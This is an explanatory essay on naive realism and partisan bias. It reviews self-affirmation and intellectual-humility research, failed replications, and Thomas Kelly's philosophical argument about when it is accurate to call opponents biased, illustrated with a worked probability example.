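Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, holds that people want to think of themselves as good and competent. This gives them a motive to overlook their biases, whereas teaching assumes they do so through ignorance. If politics is a large part of someone's identity, evidence that her side is wrong threatens her self-image, and she defends it by finding fault with the evidence or with whoever presents it. If she first reminds herself of something else she values, such as her friendships or faith, her self-worth no longer depends on the argument and she can judge the evidence more fairly.

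The procedure is usually a short writing exercise. Participants choose a value that matters to them and describe a time when they lived up to it. A control group writes about something unrelated to their self-worth. Everyone then reads or judges something political.

The early results were promising. Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues reported in 2007 that self-affirmation made Americans' judgements of a report critical of US foreign policy depend less on their politics. It also led people to concede more in a negotiation over abortion policy. Both effects appeared only when the experiment had brought participants' identity or convictions to mind. Kevin Binning and colleagues found in 2010 that self-affirmation made Democrats and Republicans less partisan in judging the candidates' debate performance before the 2008 presidential election.

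These and similar studies inspired eight research teams, which later pooled 11 experiments of their own. In 2018 the organiser had asked colleagues for any such study, whatever its result, and included every one offered, which matters because journals are more likely to publish successes. The outcomes included conspiracy beliefs, factual beliefs, partisan animosity, ratings of news sources and the conviction that one's own beliefs are superior, which is close to naive realism.

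Self-affirmation had no overall effect in any of the experiments. But the theory predicts an effect only among people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans, so the teams focused on whether self-affirmation narrowed the difference between them and everyone else. With all outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate of this interaction was 0.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. An average effect larger than about one hundredth of the scale should have shown up in the pooled data. The teams advise some caution about the averages because they combine quite different outcomes.

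The teams accept that these were conceptual replications, and they recommend that someone repeat an earlier procedure exactly with a large sample. A defender of the theory can also object that the participants may never have felt threatened, since a strong partisan answering an online survey at home has little to defend herself against. But the teams point out that the earlier successful studies did not directly threaten anyone's political identity either. Cohen and colleagues varied only how prominent that identity was, and most of the others did not do even that. Other research suggests that merely mentioning political parties is enough to bring party identity to mind.

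The earlier evidence was also weaker than it looked. Many samples were too small to test an interaction reliably. Different studies found benefits for different kinds of people, and few tried to confirm any particular pattern. One earlier study found that self-affirmation made people's views on the environment more polarized. Cohen and colleagues also had their comparison group write about failing to live up to an important value, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from making that group feel worse.

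The objection about threat is hard to settle because researchers seldom check whether the self-affirmation exercise made anyone feel more secure. They worry that asking would change the feeling. Self-affirmation has failed to reduce partisan bias in surveys, but a live argument is more threatening than a survey and could be a fairer test. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) had people debate a contentious issue face to face and coded what they said for humility. Those who had first thought about their most important values spoke more humbly.

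Other people coded this outcome from participants' behaviour, so it did not depend on participants' opinions of themselves. The emotional results, however, fit poorly with the theory that self-affirmation works by making people feel secure. It made participants feel warmer towards others, but they also reported feeling more proud, selfish, sad, scared and vulnerable, and less content. The warmer feelings did not account for the increase in humility, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

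### Intellectual humility

Many researchers study intellectual humility as a trait. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports more than a dozen measures of it, and by far the most common are questionnaires in which people describe themselves. A typical question is whether they would change their position on an important issue if someone gave them good reasons.

High scorers seem like they should be less prone to naive realism. OECS reports that they tend to know more, pay closer attention to the strength of arguments and accept less fake news. They also show less political "myside bias", the habit of favouring evidence for one's own side. In a 2020 study of two samples of Americans, Shauna Bowes and colleagues found that people with higher scores felt less partisan animosity.

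*Intellectually humble, but prejudiced people* (Colombo et al., 2021) found that humbler people were more prejudiced overall, although humility weakened the link between seeing a group as different and being prejudiced against it. OECS nevertheless cites the paper among the evidence that humility goes with less prejudice. All of these findings are correlations, so they do not show that making someone humbler would change how she sees her opponents.

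Among training methods, OECS finds most support for keeping a diary about a social conflict and referring to oneself in the third person, which is meant to help people see the conflict as an outsider would. Keith Welker and colleagues (2023) tested Perspectives, an online course that teaches skills for dealing with people of different politics, such as active listening and managing conflict. In randomised trials, the course produced small to medium gains in intellectual humility and reduced partisan animosity. Because it teaches several skills at once, the trials cannot show which of them helped. OECS says that such methods need replication before anyone can recommend them with confidence.

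A quicker method is to show people how little they know. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how a policy they felt strongly about would work. People usually discover that they can't, and in the original experiments this made their opinions more moderate, whereas listing reasons for their position did not. The idea spread widely, perhaps because it seemed to offer a way to change minds without arguing.

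The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions has failed to replicate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions were as extreme as before and they favoured their own side just as much. None of the key effects on opinion or favouritism was statistically significant, and all but one were too small for the original study to have detected. The replications did reproduce the well-established finding that justifying a belief strengthens it, so the procedure could detect changes in opinion. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists a second failed replication, by Walker and colleagues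 (2023).

People can therefore accept that they know less than they thought without becoming less sure of their position. This can be reasonable. Someone may support a carbon tax because she trusts the economists who recommend it or thinks polluters should pay, and neither reason requires being able to explain how the tax works.

Some attempts to point out people's limitations have made them more defensive. According to OECS, more recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes can increase humility if they also get a chance to affirm that being wrong is acceptable.

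### Whether people can report their own humility

Most of this evidence relies on people's descriptions of their own humility, which naive realism gives a particular reason to distrust. To answer a humility questionnaire, people have to judge by introspection how fairly they treat evidence, and the bias blind spot suggests that they are bad at this. Arrogant people may sincerely believe that they are open to correction, while humble people are more aware of the times they were not. *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "humility paradox". *Intellectual humility and the learning sciences* gives the example of a five-point scale on which a humble person might rate herself a 4 and an arrogant one a 5.

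Some evidence suggests that this happens with similar questionnaires. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people rated their ability to monitor their own thinking, then did perception and reasoning tasks and said how confident they were in their answers. Those who rated themselves highest tended to be the worst at judging how well they had done. Rating one's own humility requires the same kind of self-knowledge, though the study did not measure humility.

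Studies disagree on whether intellectual humility goes with metacognitive skill, the ability to tell when one's own judgements are right. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2023) reported that humility questionnaires do not predict this skill. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that they do when people judge news headlines, and a more recent preprint, *Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability*, also reports a link. The questionnaires probably measure something real, at least in some tasks. But a person who can tell which headlines she has misjudged may still not notice when her politics have distorted her reading of a study.

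The problem is worse in studies of training than in correlational studies. A course on humility teaches people that humility is a virtue, and some of them may raise their scores because they now want to see themselves as humble. If the course improved self-knowledge, scores could fall, because students would notice how often they dismiss other people's arguments. A higher questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence that a course has worked unless another measure also shows improvement.

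One alternative is to ask other people, as Meagher, Leman and colleagues (2015) did when they compared self-ratings with the consensus of a group. Observers can notice arrogance that people miss in themselves, but they cannot see whether someone privately considered an argument before rejecting it. Coding what people say in a debate, as Hanel and colleagues did, has the same limitation but at least records behaviour as it happens.

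Rudnev and colleagues instead asked people about particular events. They had 633 English- and Spanish-speaking North Americans and 2,567 adults in rural Honduras recall three recent disagreements: one of their choice, one in which they thought they had been wrong, and one in which they thought they had been right. Participants then answered simple questions about whether they had done six specific things a humble person might do. This method still relies on memory, but remembering recent actions is easier than judging one's own character.

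Between 74 and 81 per cent of the variation in humility was between disagreements involving the same person. How humbly people behaved depended partly on the other person's status and on whether they themselves thought they had been right or wrong. Rudnev and colleagues had expected more humility when people recognised that they were wrong. Naive realism causes harm when people feel sure that they are right, and a general humility score is a poor guide to how someone behaves then.

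## When attributing bias to an opponent is accurate

Most remedies for naive realism assume that people are wrong to think their opponents biased. Sometimes they are right. It depends on which of three claims a person has in mind:

- My opponent is biased.
- My opponent is more biased than I am.
- I am not biased.

When a well-informed person disagrees with her, someone who feels unbiased will tend to believe that she is unbiased, that her opponent is biased, and that her opponent is more biased than she is. These beliefs are easy to confuse because she tends to hold them together. The psychological evidence mainly concerns her view of herself. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that the bias blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and extends to medicine, investing and law, so anyone who feels unbiased has reason to distrust the feeling. The comparison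 with the opponent is doubtful too, because if two people each think the other is more biased, at least one of them is wrong. But none of this suggests that opponents are unbiased, and if bias is as common as psychologists think, most opponents have some.

### Kelly's argument

The philosopher Thomas Kelly goes further. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that reason often requires us to believe that those who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology. The argument runs roughly as follows:

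1. Bias, in the sense that implies criticism, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm.
2. Accuracy is such a norm for beliefs.
3. Whoever holds a view is committed to thinking that incompatible views are inaccurate.
4. So if other people's views keep departing from hers in the same direction, she is committed to thinking that they depart systematically from a norm.
5. She is therefore committed to thinking that they are biased.

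The word "systematic" separates bias from ordinary error. A referee's mistakes show bias if they favour the home team, but only incompetence if they are random. Kelly illustrates the third step with a devout student who believes his own religion is true but won't say that people of other faiths are wrong, even though his belief commits him to that conclusion.

Suppose Ana thinks immigration barely lowers wages, and Ben gives a larger figure for every industry and decade they discuss. If Ana is right, Ben's errors are all in the same direction, and she can conclude this without looking into his motives. Ben can say the same about her. Kelly (2023) argues in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* that this is why accusations of bias so often provoke the reply that the accuser is the biased one. He also argues that introspection could never reliably reveal one's own biases, however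 human minds had been built. One difficulty is that Ana can only check her estimates against the truth as she sees it, so they will match.

If Kelly is right, part of what psychologists call naive realism follows from having opinions at all. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes an experiment in which students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did. He treats this as an effect of naive realism. But the critics believed the president had made a serious mistake, and a mistake needs an explanation that a good decision doesn't. We should therefore expect some difference between the groups even if everyone had reasoned well.

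However, one wrong decision is not a pattern, so it would not by itself justify the students' judgement. The reviewer of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) overlooks this when he writes that two equally informed people with contrary political views are each bound to think the other biased. "Biased" is also a milder charge here than it sounds, because in Kelly's view a person can be biased without being irrational or immoral, and morality and rationality sometimes even require bias.

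Partisans usually think their opponents are worse than biased. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, asked 481 Americans how many liberals and conservatives fitted various descriptions, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). On average, participants rated opponents 4.4 for unintelligence, which included being irrational and impossible to reason with, and 3.7 for immorality. They rated their own side 2.8 and 2.5. Kelly's argument does not support calling opponents unintelligent or immoral.

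### Error or bias

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects the assumption that accuracy is one of the norms whose violation counts as bias. People once believed that the sun goes round the earth because their evidence pointed that way. They were wrong, but he thinks they were obviously not biased. In his view, the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, and truth is what one hopes to reach by doing so.

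The reviewer offers this partly as a repair, since bias could still be a systematic departure from a norm. But with this change, the argument about opponents no longer works. If the norm is to follow the evidence, Ana can't infer Ben's bias from his estimates alone. She also has to know what he has read, because he may have seen only the studies that found large effects and drawn the right conclusion from them.

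Kelly argues in a talk abstract, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that a person's social environment can make him biased even if his thinking is faultless. On that view, a one-sided reading list could be enough to make Ben biased.

The reviewer also gives examples of systematic error that nobody would call bias. Some people repeatedly make the same mistake in logic. A basketball referee might misunderstand a rule and always penalise the attacker when the defender was at fault, whichever team is attacking. Kelly replies that he is sharpening the concept of bias and that his version may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks these differences are too large to be marginal.

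Kelly also distinguishes a sense of "bias" that implies no criticism, as when we call a coin biased. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues that this distinction does not rescue the definition from counterexamples, and doubts that such a sense exists. Kelly defends the distinction in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), where he also accepts that the credibility of his claims depends partly on further empirical research.

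Some of this dispute is about what "bias" means. If following one-sided evidence counts as bias, people will often be right to call their opponents biased, but the charge is mild and better information might correct the bias. If bias means mishandling evidence, the charge is more serious and disagreement alone doesn't establish it. The naive realist Ross and Ward described makes the more serious charge, because she attributes the disagreement to bias only after deciding that her opponent already has the facts.

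### Using bias to dismiss a disagreement

Even if Ana is justified in thinking Ben biased, she may not be justified in ignoring him. If she reasons that she is right, so he is wrong, so he must be biased, so his disagreement doesn't count, she is using her confidence in her view to dismiss a challenge to it. Ballantyne calls this "dogmatic dismissal" and rejects it because it would let anyone dismiss any critic, including one who plainly knows more. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen defends a related rule, that people should assess an opponent's credentials without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question.

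Ballantyne considers three better ways to show that an opponent is biased. One is to point to evidence so strong that only bias could explain why an informed person resists it, as with clever members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space. Few of the disagreements people care about involve evidence that strong.

Sometimes an opponent has a known source of bias. In an example of Christensen's, a man who thinks Aksel played better than Kirsten at a school music contest turns out to be Aksel's father. That seems a good reason to discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional judge with special training in avoiding favouritism. To discount an opponent's opinion for bias properly, one has to look for facts that would make the opponent more trustworthy, and people who expect their critics to be biased seldom look for them.

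The last strategy is to argue that one side must be biased and that it is the other side. Ballantyne compares someone who tries this to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin the pilot's reasoning while it still feels sound to her, so she can't rely on rechecking her fuel calculations and needs an oxygen detector. A person who knows about the bias blind spot also needs a check other than introspection, and Ballantyne thinks few people have one. Learning what other people were thinking doesn't help much either. In experiments by Pronin and Kugler, observers read or heard detailed reports of others' thoughts and believed them, but still considered themselves less biased than those people.

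Ballantyne concludes that we can dismiss our opponents' disagreement less often than we would like, and should therefore hold some controversial views with less confidence. He does not conclude that opponents are usually unbiased. His view is compatible with much of what Kelly says, because Kelly's main claim is about what people must believe about their opponents if they keep their own views.

Kelly thinks people who happen to be unbiased are generally in a stronger position than biased people to resist pressure from disagreement. He defended this claim in *Bias Defended* (2024) after Jonathan Matheson criticised his account in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024). The Notre Dame reviewer objects that reliability is not the same as rationality. He imagines a blindfolded man with an inborn compass who points north correctly ten times out of ten but has no evidence of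 his gift. The man is reliable, but the reviewer thinks it is no more rational for him to trust his answer than for someone who guessed correctly.

Kelly's claim may be true, but it is hard to act on, because a biased person who feels unbiased will also think that it applies to her. Machuca argues that self-trust and what we know about ourselves can rarely justify favouring our own side, because our information about both sides' reliability is limited or inaccurate. Kelly himself suspects that people with accurate views tend to choose good sources and become more accurate, while biased people misjudge whom to trust and become less accurate.

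### A worked example

A numerical example shows the effect of trusting oneself. Suppose half of all people are biased about a yes-or-no question. Unbiased people answer it correctly 80 per cent of the time and biased people 40 per cent, and people's errors are independent. Ana answers yes and Ben answers no.

If Ana is certainly right, Ben is wrong. Out of 100 people, 30 would be biased and wrong (60 per cent of 50) and 10 would be unbiased and wrong (20 per cent of 50). The probability that Ben is biased is therefore 30 in 40, or 75 per cent. This is a version of Kelly's argument, since Ana has learned nothing about Ben except his answer. If Ben got three separate questions of this kind wrong, the probability would rise to 96 per cent, so a pattern of error is much stronger evidence of bias than a single mistake.

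Now suppose Ana starts out 60 per cent sure, which is how often people in this population are right on average. She could be right and Ben wrong (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), or she could be wrong and Ben right (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). These are equally likely, so her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If Ben is wrong, there is a 75 per cent chance that he is biased. If he is right, the chance is 33 per cent, because 20 of the 60 people who answer correctly are biased. Averaging the two gives about a 54 per cent chance that Ben is biased.

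Ben can do the same calculation and get a 54 per cent probability that Ana is biased. Unless Ana knows of a relevant difference between herself and Ben, she should accept that figure for herself. Their disagreement raises the probability that at least one of them is biased from 75 to 83 per cent, but it doesn't help identify which one.

Ana might instead take it for granted that she is unbiased. She would then start 80 per cent sure.

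| What Ana assumes about herself | Her confidence before hearing Ben | Her confidence afterwards | Probability that Ben is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is certainly right | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| She is certainly unbiased | 80% | 73% | 64% |
| She is as likely to be biased as anyone | 60% | 50% | 54% |

If Ben makes the same assumption about himself, he and Ana will each be 73 per cent sure of opposite answers, and they can't both be right to be that confident. Exempting herself from bias therefore makes Ana overconfident. But Ben is more likely than not to be biased in every row of the table, so her charge against him would be probable even if she didn't exempt herself.

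Whether Ana is accurate in calling Ben biased depends largely on how common bias is. If only one person in ten were biased, there would be just a 25 per cent chance that Ben was biased, even if Ana were certainly right about the question they disagree on.

### How biased opponents are

Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments on partisan bias, with more than 18,000 participants. As in the death-penalty studies, participants evaluated information that was identical except for whether it supported or challenged their politics. They judged it more favourably when it supported their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245 (a d of about 0.5). The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were statistically indistinguishable. On these results, liberals and conservatives are both right to think the other side is biased, but wrong if they think their own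 side is less biased.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost (2019) called this a false equivalence. They argued that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between left and right. They also denied that the experiments measured an irrational bias. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a doctor should question a test result that conflicts with everything else she knows about a patient. Without a standard of accuracy, nobody can say whether the suspicion is excessive, and the same degree of favouritism might be sensible on one side but a distortion on the other.

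This is a strong objection to reading the meta-analysis as proof that both sides reason equally badly. Baron and Jost also argue that other research shows that liberals have better reasoning habits. Even if that is true on average, a particular liberal couldn't conclude from it that she is less biased than the conservative she is arguing with.

The blind-spot surveys did not show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) tested this by comparing predictions with behaviour. Before a charity flower sale at their university, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one. Only 43 per cent did, so students overestimated themselves by 40 points and their peers by 13. Further experiments suggested that people consider what usually happens when they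 predict others' behaviour but ignore it when they predict their own.

This supports the view that the main error is exempting oneself, but only indirectly, because it concerns fellow students buying flowers, not political opponents weighing evidence. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) measured bias more directly, using classic reasoning problems. They found that people who reported less of a blind spot were generally no better at avoiding the biases, so seeing oneself as unusually objective was a poor guide to performance.

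People can also be too cynical about each other's biases. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) asked married couples to divide responsibility for good and bad things in their shared lives, and to predict how their spouses would divide it. People expected their spouses to take too much of the credit and too little of the blame, but spouses tended to take too much of both. They were right to expect a bias but wrong to assume it would be selfish. If spouses make this mistake, political opponents probably do too.

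Opponents' conduct complicates the matter because it is real evidence about them. In *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Michael Pasek and colleagues asked 2,200 American partisans how important they found things like fraud-free elections and equal rights. Both parties averaged about 90 out of 100. But Democrats thought the average Republican would score 32 to 39 points below the average Democrat, and Republicans thought Democrats would score about 40 points below Republicans. Pasek and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have drawn conclusions from Republican attempts to overturn an election, and Republicans from false claims that Democrats had stolen it. If so, Democrats were generalising too far from real events, while Republicans were relying on a theft that never happened.

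Taken at face value, these numbers count against the idea that exempting oneself is the main error, because people guessed their own side's answers well and badly underestimated the other side's. But the comparison relies on what people say about their own values, as Lees and Cikara's did with hostility. Pasek and colleagues acknowledge that commitment to democracy may be shallower than people report, and that partisans may be overestimating their own side. In that case, some of their suspicion of the other party is justified, and they should be suspicious of their own party too.
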